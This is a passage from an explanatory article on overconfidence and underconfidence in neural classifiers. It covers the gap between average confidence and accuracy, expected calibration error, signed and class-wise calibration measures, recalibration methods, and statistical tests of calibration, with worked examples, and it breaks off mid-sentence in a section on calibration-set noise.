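# Overconfidence and Underconfidence in Neural Classifiers: Average Confidence, Accuracy and Post-Hoc Recalibration

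## What are confidence, accuracy and recalibration?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort photographs by kind of animal, film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, which usually output a probability for every class as well as a label. People use these probabilities to make decisions, such as when a hospital sends a scan to a radiologist if the network's probability for its answer is below 90%. This rule works only if the network is right about as often as its probabilities imply.

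A classifier is overconfident if the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher than its rate of correct answers, and underconfident if they are lower. The simplest check uses a set of labelled examples to compare the average probability the network assigned to its answers with the share of those answers that were right. The usual fix is recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities after training.

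### From an input to a confidence

Take a photograph of a cat and a network with three classes: cat, dog and fox. The layers of the network turn the pixels into three raw scores, the logits, one for each class. Suppose they are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function makes it one, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

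$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, so the probabilities are 65.9% for cat, 24.2% for dog and 9.9% for fox. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, cat, and its confidence is that probability, 65.9%. Confidence is always at least $1/K$, because the $K$ probabilities sum to one and the largest is at least their average.

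The softmax output depends only on the differences between the logits. Adding 5 to all three logits does not change the probabilities. Doubling all three keeps cat as the top class but raises the confidence to 86%. Two networks can therefore predict the same label for every input with very different confidence.

A language model becomes a classifier in much the same way. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) describes the standard arrangement for BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large body of text. BERT takes in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the first of which is always a special marker. The smaller version of the model passes them through 12 blocks of layers and produces a list of 768 numbers for each token. The classifier uses only the marker's list, which represents the whole text, and multiplies it by a new matrix of weights called the classification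 head. For a sentiment task with the labels positive, negative and neutral, an example that *PLEX* (2025) uses, the head has 3 × 768 weights and produces three logits. Fine-tuning then adjusts the head and all of BERT's own weights together to raise the log-probability of the correct label. From the logits onwards, the calculation is the same for a review as for the cat. The model's confidence is a probability over the three labels, which is unrelated to a chatbot's written statement that it is "90% sure" of an answer.

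### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Over $n$ labelled examples, with $\hat p_i$ the confidence of prediction $i$, $\hat y_i$ the predicted class and $y_i$ the true one, the confidence gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A network with an average confidence of 88% and 800 correct answers out of 1,000 has a gap of +8 percentage points. It is overconfident.

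Calibration is a stricter demand. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The same must hold at every other level of confidence:

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

Calibration can't be checked on a single prediction. As Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, each prediction is either right or wrong, so any confidence other than 0 or 1 will differ from the outcome. But if a classifier makes ten predictions with 70% confidence and seven are right, those predictions are perfectly calibrated as a group.

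The idea is much older than neural networks and comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, grouped by the stated chance of rain. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

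Hallenbeck's grouping is still the standard method. Confidences are continuous and few predictions share the same value, so the analyst sorts predictions into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. It is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it. The usual diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only three.

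The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and weights it by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 predictions in three classes and five bins of equal width. The lowest bin is empty because confidence with three classes cannot be below 33%.

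| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40% | 7 | 38% | 43% | −5 points |
| 40–60% | 10 | 56% | 30% | +26 points |
| 60–80% | 11 | 75% | 45% | +30 points |
| 80–100% | 2 | 95% | 100% | −5 points |

The weighted average of the absolute differences, the ECE, is about 21%. Over all 30 predictions, the average confidence is 61.6% and the accuracy is 43.3%, which gives a confidence gap of +18 points. The ECE has no sign, so it does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

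ECE also depends on how the predictions are binned, a choice unrelated to the classifier. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from ensembles of decision trees, uses ten. Other researchers put the same number of predictions in each bin. The same predictions can give a different ECE under each scheme, so comparing figures from different papers requires some care.

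### The top class and the rest

Everything so far concerns only the largest probability. Suppose a skin classifier gives 100 patients the same output: harmless mole 80%, wart 19%, melanoma 1%. If 80 of them have moles, 5 have warts and 15 have melanomas, the confidence of 80% equals the accuracy and the ECE is zero, even though melanoma is fifteen times as common as the classifier predicted.

This classifier satisfies top-class calibration, also called confidence calibration, but not full calibration, which requires that among all inputs that receive a given list of probabilities, the true classes occur in those proportions. Classwise calibration lies between the two and checks the probabilities of each class separately. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) proposed a version of the ECE for it. Lane cares about the difference because, as in the example, the right action in safety-critical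 work may depend on an unlikely outcome with severe consequences. Top-class calibration is still the most common form, partly because some classifiers report only the top probability, and the confidence gap concerns this form.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins and use the label of every example directly. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the scores for one example are

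$$\text{log loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \ln p_k, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

and the score of a classifier is the average over the test examples. Lower is better. The log loss is simply minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the animal in the photograph is indeed a cat, the prediction above has a log loss of 0.42 and a Brier score of 0.18. If it is a dog, they rise to 1.42 and 1.02.

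The log loss and the Brier score are both proper scores, meaning that reporting the true probabilities gives the best result on average. In a two-class problem where the first class is correct 80% of the time, reporting 80% for that class gives an expected log loss of 0.50, while reporting 95% gives 0.64 and reporting 65% gives 0.55. The overconfident report raises the log loss more than the underconfident one, but both have an expected Brier score of 0.365, compared with 0.32 for the true probability. The log loss is infinite when the true class was given a probability of zero.

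A proper score, however, measures both calibration and how well the classifier separates the classes. Silva Filho and colleagues split the Brier score of another small example, 0.71, into a calibration loss of 0.19 and a refinement loss of 0.52. The refinement loss arises because the classifier gives the same probabilities to examples of different classes, and correcting those probabilities cannot separate the examples. The ECE does not measure this separation, so a classifier that reports the overall class proportions for every input can score a perfect zero. This is a good reason to report both kinds of measure.

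### LeNet and ResNet

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that a modern network was more accurate than an older one but much worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, they compared a five-layer LeNet (a 1998 design) with a 110-layer ResNet (a 2016 design). The LeNet classified about 55% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to that. The ResNet classified about 69% correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. In the paper's results tables, the LeNet has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet with 72% accuracy has an ECE of 16.53%.

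Guo and colleagues suggest an explanation, though they say they cannot claim causality. Training minimises the log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the log loss by raising the network's confidence, and a large network has the capacity to raise it very high. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the log loss on the same images got worse, so the network's confidence became less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

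*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the later image classifiers ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident rather than overconfident on familiar data.

### Recalibration and the three-way split

Post-hoc recalibration leaves the trained network unchanged and adds a small function after it that turns the original probabilities or logits into better ones. Developers normally use training data to fit the network, a separate labelled calibration set to fit the recalibration function, and test data only to measure the result. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. They call the calibration set the validation set, and note that it can be the same set used to tune the training settings.

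The training images are unsuitable for fitting the recalibration. A large network classifies almost all of them correctly, with confidence near 100%, so it may show hardly any overconfidence on them even if it is very overconfident on new images.

*Beta calibration* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives another reason not to fit on the test images, for two-class problems. If the classifier gives every example a different score, a function can map the scores of positive examples to 1 and all others to 0. It is then perfectly calibrated on these examples, with zero ECE and zero log loss, but it has only memorised their labels and is likely to be wildly overconfident on new examples. A function with a single adjustable parameter cannot memorise the labels in this way, but fitting it on the test images would still make its test result somewhat too good, and a comparison of methods would favour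 the most flexible one. Even a proper split assumes that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution, as Guo and colleagues state.

Three recalibration methods recur in this literature. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature, chosen to minimise the log loss on the calibration set. Isotonic regression replaces each probability with the value of a non-decreasing step function chosen to minimise the squared error. Beta calibration fits a smooth three-parameter curve, derived by assuming that the classifier's scores within each of two classes have a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). Isotonic regression and beta calibration are methods for two classes, so a classifier with more classes needs one fitted function per class, which treats that class as positive and all the others as negative.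 The results are then rescaled to sum to one.

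## What does the gap between average confidence and accuracy show, and what does it hide?

The confidence gap is computed from just two averages, and unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), it shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident overall. But because it averages over the whole test set, overconfidence on some inputs offsets underconfidence on others, and the gap then understates how miscalibrated the classifier is.

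### The gap as a signed calibration error

Suppose an analyst computes the ECE but keeps the sign of each bin's error, subtracting accuracy from confidence. A bin's average confidence is the sum of its confidences divided by its size, and its accuracy is its number of correct predictions divided by the same size. The bin's weight in the ECE, $|B_m|/n$, cancels that division:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i \in B_m}\bigl(\hat p_i - \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\bigr) = \text{gap}$$

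Every prediction belongs to exactly one bin, so the double sum counts each prediction once. It therefore equals the confidence gap for any number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions.

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, which gives a second fact:

$$|\text{gap}| \le \text{ECE}$$

The size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy equals the expected calibration error (ECE) if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident. In the 30-prediction example from Silva Filho and colleagues, two bins are overconfident and two are slightly underconfident, so the gap of +18 points is below the ECE of 21%.

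Splitting a bin in two leaves the gap unchanged, but it can raise the ECE and never lowers it. With a single bin, the ECE is the absolute gap. With one bin per prediction, it is the average distance between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence is always very close to 80%, the gap is about zero, and so is the ECE with a single bin. With one bin per prediction, the ECE is about 32%, because 80% of the predictions are 0.2 away from their outcome and 20% are 0.8 away.

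Lane uses the term "global metrics" for measures that compare only the two overall averages. One of them, the global squared bias, squares the difference between the averages. Lane calls it crude because badly calibrated regions of the reliability diagram can cancel each other out. Another global metric divides the expected number of cases in a class by the observed number, so its ideal value is 1.

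### Names and signs

The signed sum has several names, and its sign convention varies between papers. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) calls it the miscalibration score and subtracts accuracy from confidence. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) calls it the signed expected calibration error (sECE) and subtracts confidence from accuracy. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) describes an "expected signed calibration error" (ESCE), which Verhaeghe and colleagues had proposed for models that detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

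| Name | Source | What it subtracts | A positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration score (MCS) | Ao and colleagues | Confidence minus accuracy | Overconfident |
| sECE | Seligmann and colleagues | Accuracy minus confidence | Underconfident |
| ESCE | Sumler and colleagues | Share of positive cases minus predicted probability of the positive class | Probability of the positive class too low |

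An sECE of −0.045 is thus a confidence gap of +4.5 points.

The ESCE differs from the confidence gap in more than its sign, because for two classes it uses the probability of the positive class even when the classifier predicts the negative one. Suppose a classifier gives half of its patients a 90% probability of atrial fibrillation and the other half 10%, when 80% of the first half and 20% of the second have it. Its confidence is 90% for every patient and its accuracy is 80%, so the confidence gap is +10 points. The ESCE is zero even though every prediction is overconfident, because the probability of atrial fibrillation is 10 points too high in the first half and 10 points too low in the second, and these errors cancel. Readers of papers on two-class problems therefore need to know which probability a signed calibration error uses.

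### A gap of zero with an ECE of 20%

The confidence gap has a similar blind spot. Suppose a classifier makes half of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and the other half with 0.6:

| Share of predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Half | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The gap is zero. The ECE, with the two confidence levels in separate bins, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20.

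This kind of error can do harm. Suppose a hospital accepts the classifier's answer when its confidence is at least 80% and sends the other scans to a radiologist. It will accept answers that are right 70% of the time and pay a radiologist to check answers that are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, so an administrator who looked only at those two figures would find nothing wrong.

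### Separate amounts of overconfidence and underconfidence

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, so that neither can hide the other. Let $a(p)$ be the true accuracy of the classifier at confidence $p$. The two components are

$$\text{over} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(p - a(p),\,0)\bigr], \qquad \text{under} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(a(p) - p,\,0)\bigr]$$

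where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all predictions. At any given confidence, the classifier is overconfident, underconfident or exactly right, so at most one of the two terms is above zero. The components therefore add up to the total calibration error, the quantity that the ECE estimates with bins. Their difference, over minus under, is the confidence gap.

In the example above, each component is 0.10, because half of the predictions are 0.20 too high and the other half are 0.20 too low. The components add up to 0.20, and their difference is zero. Berta and colleagues define the split for two-class problems and apply it to the top class when there are more classes.

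A reader can also recover the components from published figures. Within any set of bins,

$$\text{over} = \frac{\text{ECE} + \text{gap}}{2}, \qquad \text{under} = \frac{\text{ECE} - \text{gap}}{2}$$

The 30 predictions of Silva Filho and colleagues show about 20 points of overconfidence and 1.5 points of underconfidence. Readers can calculate both amounts for any paper that reports the signed and unsigned errors.

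Berta and colleagues estimate the overconfidence and underconfidence components without bins. They divide the test set into five parts and recalibrate each part with a function fitted on the other four. For the overconfidence component, they take each prediction whose confidence the function lowers and subtract 1 from its original confidence if the prediction was correct, or 0 if it was wrong. They add up these differences and divide by the number of all predictions in the test set. They compute the underconfidence component in the same way from the predictions whose confidence the function raises, but reverse the sign.

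The fitted function only has to get the direction of each correction right, because the calculation doesn't use the correction's size. A wrong direction lowers the estimate on average, so the method tends to underestimate calibration error, whereas noise within the bins pushes the ordinary ECE up. Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data. They generated new labels from a fitted model so that they knew the true calibration error, and the median estimate was 84% of the true value. They tested only the estimate of the total error, not the estimates of its two components.

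### Classes and groups

Errors can also cancel between kinds of input, which bins don't separate because they sort predictions by confidence. Ao and colleagues compute a separate miscalibration score for the test images of each true class. They acknowledge that the overall score mostly indicates direction, not magnitude, because positive and negative values cancel. For a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, 48.3% of the classes were underconfident, by an average of 4.2 points, and 51.7% were overconfident, by an average of 7.4 points. If the classes are equally large, average confidence over all images exceeds accuracy by only about 1.8 points.

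These class-wise scores can be large even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 80% of scans are healthy and 20% diseased, and a classifier gives every scan an 80% probability of being healthy. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence. But its accuracy is 100% on the healthy scans, a gap of −20 points, and zero on the diseased scans, a gap of +80 points. Recalibration alone cannot remove these gaps, because the classifier assigns its confidence without access to the true class. Grouping scans by predicted class rather than true class avoids this problem.

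The weighted subset miscalibration score, the summary score in the main results of Ao and colleagues, also differs from the confidence gap. It adds up the overconfident and underconfident classes separately, then multiplies each sum by the share of classes on that side, so the side with more classes counts for more than its share of the images. If 60 out of 100 equally large classes are underconfident by 4 points and 40 are overconfident by 8, the gap is +0.8 points but the weighted score is −0.16. The classifier is slightly overconfident on average, but its weighted score is negative, as it would be for an underconfident classifier.

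A class-wise gap can also use the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one. The multi-class difference of confidence and accuracy, which Lane lists among the global metrics, compares the average probability of each class with that class's share of the data. The skin classifier described earlier always reports 80% mole, 19% wart and 1% melanoma, when the true shares are 80%, 5% and 15%. Its confidence gap is zero, but its class gaps are 0, +14 and −14 points, which average 9.3 points in absolute value. The measure therefore shows that the classifier underestimates melanoma, though errors within a class can still cancel.

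The overall gap can also hide an opposite gap within a group of inputs. In CivilComments, one of the tasks that Seligmann and colleagues studied, a fine-tuned language model decides whether an online comment is toxic. They trained one version with SWAG, a method that averages over many slightly different sets of network weights. Over all comments, this version was underconfident, with an accuracy of 87.7% and a confidence gap of −15.2 points. In the group of comments on which its accuracy was lowest, 44.8%, the gap was +18.4 points. The ECE over all comments was 15.2%, equal to the absolute gap, so it did not reveal the overconfident group either. Choosing the group with the lowest accuracy does favour finding overconfidence, but a developer who raised the model's confidence on all comments to close the overall gap would still have made this group's overconfidence worse.

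### Calibrated but uninformative confidence

A classifier that gives the same output for every input can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, and the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy is then zero too. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) discusses such a flat profile, in which every confidence equals the overall accuracy. If that accuracy were 75%, a hospital could not use the confidences to decide which scans need a second look, because every scan would have a confidence of 75%.

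They propose a companion measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the share of the total confidence that falls on correct predictions:

$$\text{cwA} = \frac{\sum_i \hat p_i\,\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)}{\sum_i \hat p_i} = \text{accuracy} + \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{confidence},\ \text{correctness})}{\text{average confidence}}$$

The covariance is positive if correct predictions tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. For the flat profile, the covariance is zero, so the confidence-weighted accuracy is 75%, the same as the ordinary accuracy. In the cancellation example, the confidence-weighted accuracy is 74%, one point below the ordinary accuracy, because the more confident predictions are wrong more often. The confidence gap is zero for both classifiers, although confidence is uninformative in the first and misleading in the second.

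The gap and the ECE also count 5 points of overconfidence equally at every level of confidence. At a confidence of 55%, the classifier is then wrong 50% of the time instead of 45%. At 95%, it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%, which is twice as often as a user would expect. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore count each wrong prediction as 1 divided by one minus its confidence, count each correct prediction as 0, and average over all predictions. A calibrated classifier scores about 1. Among 1,000 predictions, one wrong answer at a confidence of 99.999% adds 100 to this score, but at most 0.1 points to the confidence gap. The measure's weakness is that a single mislabelled test example can have the same effect.

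Sumler and colleagues take a milder approach. They argue that overconfidence is the more dangerous error, for instance in a classifier that decides whether a plane can land safely. For two classes, their entropic calibration difference weights each prediction's confidence minus correctness by the log-odds of the confidence, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.41 at 0.6. The cancellation example then scores (0.2 × 2.20 − 0.2 × 0.41) / 2 = +0.18, which indicates overconfidence. But the score is still a signed average, so other combinations of errors can bring it to zero. It is also zero for a classifier that always reports 50%.

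### How often do errors cancel in practice?

Seligmann and colleagues found that cancellation is usually a minor problem. They compared ordinary training with Bayesian methods, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network. Their classification tasks included wildlife camera photographs, satellite images, microscope images of cells, online comments and product reviews. They also tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on increasingly corrupted copies of its test images. They reported the signed and unsigned errors for every model, using ten bins throughout. The two were almost always very close in size, because most models were either overconfident for nearly all of their predictions or underconfident for nearly all of them.

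The results on the uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images support this. For 13 of the 16 methods, the ECE and the absolute gap agree to within 0.1 points. The other three have an ECE below 2%. The table shows one case of agreement and four of the exceptions, with the components calculated from the two published errors.

| Model and data | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence gap | Over | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
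| Single network, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 4.5% | +4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ensemble of networks, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 1.0% | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| SVGD, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 1.8% | −0.3 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| SNGP, most corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 65.7% | 8.4% | +1.7 | 5.05 | 3.35 |
| Ensemble of networks, cell images like those in training | 15.6% | 6.6% | +2.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

SVGD trains several copies of a network while pushing them to differ, and SNGP replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model meant to be less certain far from the training data. On the corrupted images, SNGP's ECE was five times as large as its gap of +1.7 points, so the gap alone would make it look nearly calibrated. Sampling noise may explain part of the smaller differences in the table.

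The agreement between the ECE and the gap for the single network is also less impressive than it looks. The network's average confidence was 97%, only 3 points below 100%, so at most 30% of its predictions can have had a confidence below 90%. At least 70% must therefore have fallen in the highest of the ten bins. If overconfident and underconfident predictions within that bin offset each other, they would reduce both the ECE and the gap.

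Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, give a reason to worry more about cancellation. They studied regularised training, which discourages high confidence as the network learns. Label smoothing, for example, sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%. With ten classes and a typical strength of 0.05, the target is 95.5% for the correct class and 0.5% for each of the others. They also tested a penalty on large logits and the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies with high probability.

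They trained a 32-layer ResNet on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For text, they trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic. They ran each experiment five times and measured the ECE with 15 bins, before and after temperature scaling.

| Dataset | Standard training, before | Standard training, after | Label smoothing, before | Label smoothing, after |
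|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% | 0.72% | 1.84% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% | 0.95% | 2.72% | 2.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% | 1.35% | 2.27% | 1.37% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% | 3.11% | 5.85% | 5.22% |

Label smoothing gave a much lower ECE than standard training before temperature scaling, but after scaling the standard network had a clearly lower ECE on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100 the two were about the same. The focal loss also had a higher ECE than standard training on every dataset after scaling, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 87.8% against 90.5%. Only the penalty on logits beat standard training after scaling, with an ECE of 2.71% against 3.11% on 20 Newsgroups.

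Wang and colleagues conclude that regularisation only brings average confidence across the whole dataset into line with accuracy, without making confidence right for different kinds of example. Their reliability diagrams for CIFAR-10 show that the regularised networks remained overconfident on uncertain examples, with or without temperature scaling. In a second experiment, when they trained on more CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose and the lowest ECE came from weaker regularisation. This is what one would expect if regularisation mainly lowers average confidence to a level that happens to match the accuracy.

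Wang and colleagues also found a possible cause. They measured how hard each training image was by the point in training after which the network always classified it correctly. After standard training, the largest logits were spread over a wide range that partly separated easy images from hard ones. Regularisation, and label smoothing in particular, squeezed them into a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped. Wang and colleagues think this loses information that recalibration would need.

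The experimental design limits this conclusion. Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strength by the ECE on the test data before recalibration. This favours the regularised networks in the "before" columns, but a weaker setting might have done better after temperature scaling. The regularised networks also kept some of the information needed for recalibration. Wang and colleagues tried histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data and so can raise some confidences while lowering others. It reduced the ECE of label smoothing on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%, close to the 0.74% it gave for standard training. A more flexible function could therefore correct much of the error that temperature scaling left behind.

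They then tried the opposite of regularisation, an "inverse focal loss" that gives more weight to examples with high probability. It made the networks more overconfident in most cases, but after temperature scaling, networks trained with it had lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than those trained with the standard loss. A large gap before recalibration is therefore a poor predictor of how well calibrated a network can become.

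The two findings are compatible because they concern different networks. Most of the models that Seligmann and colleagues tested erred clearly in one direction, so little of their error could cancel out. Wang and colleagues selected regularised networks for a low ECE, which requires a small gap, so any calibration error beyond that gap had to come from errors that cancel. Seligmann and colleagues' ensembles and SVGD also had small gaps and an ECE several times as large. A large gap is solid evidence of miscalibration because the ECE on the same data must be at least as large, but a gap near zero is weak evidence of calibration, especially when the developers have tuned the network or its training to produce one.

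## How large must the gap be to mean anything?

A test set is only a sample, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier will almost never show a confidence gap of exactly zero. The sampling noise is easy to calculate because the gap is an average over test cases.

### The standard error of the gap

For each test case, take the confidence and subtract 1 if the prediction is right or 0 if it is wrong. The gap is the mean of these differences, and its standard error depends on how much they vary:

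$$d_i = \hat p_i - \mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ and $n$ is the number of test cases. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the gap the classifier would have on unlimited data from the same source.

Suppose a classifier has a confidence close to 90% on each of 2,000 test cases. The gap is the average of confidence minus correctness, which is about −0.1 for each right answer and +0.9 for each wrong one. If the classifier is calibrated, these values have a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the gap has a standard error of 0.3/√2000, or 0.67 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets will show a gap between −1.3 and +1.3 points. A measured gap of 3 points is far outside this range, but one of 0.5 points is well inside it, and distinguishing a gap that small from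 zero would take about 14,000 test cases.

The bootstrap gives nearly the same answer without a formula. As Lane describes it, the analyst draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the measure. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

Both methods assume that the test cases are independent. If the 2,000 cases are scans of 500 patients, four each, and the classifier gets either all four of a patient's scans right or all four wrong, the test set holds only 500 independent results and the standard error doubles to 1.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of language model tests, gives formulas for clustered data like this. A bootstrap can account for the clustering by drawing whole patients instead of single scans.

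### Testing the hypothesis of calibration

A slightly different calculation asks how surprising the gap would be if every confidence were correct. A prediction with confidence $\hat p_i$ would then be right with probability $\hat p_i$, and its outcome would have variance $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \hat p_i\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}}$$

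and it approximately follows a standard normal distribution if the classifier is calibrated. The subtraction runs the other way here, so overconfidence makes $z$ negative. In the example, a calibrated classifier would get 1,800 answers right, give or take √180 = 13.4. With 1,740 right answers, a gap of +3 points, $z$ is −4.5, and a calibrated classifier would stray that far less than once in 100,000 test sets. With 1,790 right answers, a gap of +0.5 points, $z$ is −0.75, and it would stray that far about 45% of the time.

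Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, use this statistic for two-class risk models in medicine. Based on simulations, they suggest that the sum under the square root should be at least 30 for the normal approximation to hold. Reaching 30 takes about 330 test cases at a confidence of 90% and about 3,000 at 99%, where wrong answers are rarer.

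With fewer cases, the analyst can use simulation. Each run keeps the confidences fixed and randomly marks each prediction right or wrong, with the probability of being right equal to its confidence. Many runs show which gaps arise by chance. The 30 predictions of Silva Filho and colleagues, with their gap of +18 points, need this simulation because the sum under the root is only about 6, even though $z$ is about −2.2. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the same kind of simulation for any calibration measure, drawing new class labels from the classifier's own probabilities.

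With a large test set, even a small gap can be distinguished from chance. For 50,000 cases at 90% confidence, the standard error is 0.13 points, so a gap of half a point is clearly real, though it may be too small to affect any decision. Lane notes that a big enough sample will always lead to rejecting the hypothesis of perfect calibration, since no real classifier is perfectly calibrated.

### Spiegelhalter's test and the bridge test

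Another widely used test, Spiegelhalter's, comes from the Brier score. It multiplies each difference by a weight that depends on the confidence:

$$z_S = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \hat p_i\bigr)(1-2\hat p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2\hat p_i)^2\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}}$$

The weight is zero at a confidence of 50% and largest near 100%, so confident predictions count most, as *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) explains. If all confidences are equal, the weight cancels and the two tests agree except for the sign.

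The plain $z$ and Spiegelhalter's statistic can disagree completely when confidences vary. In the earlier example of errors that cancel, half of the predictions are overconfident by 20 points and the other half are underconfident by 20. With 2,000 cases, the plain $z$ is zero and Spiegelhalter's is 14.6. But Spiegelhalter's test can also miss miscalibration, because the weight it gives each error changes sign at 50% confidence, and with many classes the top confidence is often lower than that. If half of the predictions have 70% confidence and 60% accuracy and the rest have 30% confidence and 20% accuracy, the classifier is overconfident by 10 points throughout. With 2,000 cases again, Spiegelhalter's statistic is zero, while the plain $z$ is −9.8. Lane also cites experiments on deliberately miscalibrated classifiers in which Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence than the Hosmer–Lemeshow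 test, which compares predicted and observed counts in bins.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau keep the plain $z$ and add a second statistic to detect errors that cancel out. They sort the predictions by confidence and add up the differences one at a time, scaled so that the running total ends at $z$. They then subtract the steady drift towards $z$ and record the largest remaining deviation. For a calibrated classifier this deviation exceeds 1.36 only 5% of the time, but in the cancellation example it is about 11. The two statistics are independent in large samples, so their p-values can be combined into a single "bridge" test.

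### Noise from the calibration set

Recalibration adds a second source of error. Suppose a method adjusts the confidences until their average equals the accuracy on 1,000 calibration cases, again near 90%. The accuracy on those cases is itself uncertain, and the method inherits a standard error of 0.3/√1000, or 0.95 points. The test set adds its own 0.67 points. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

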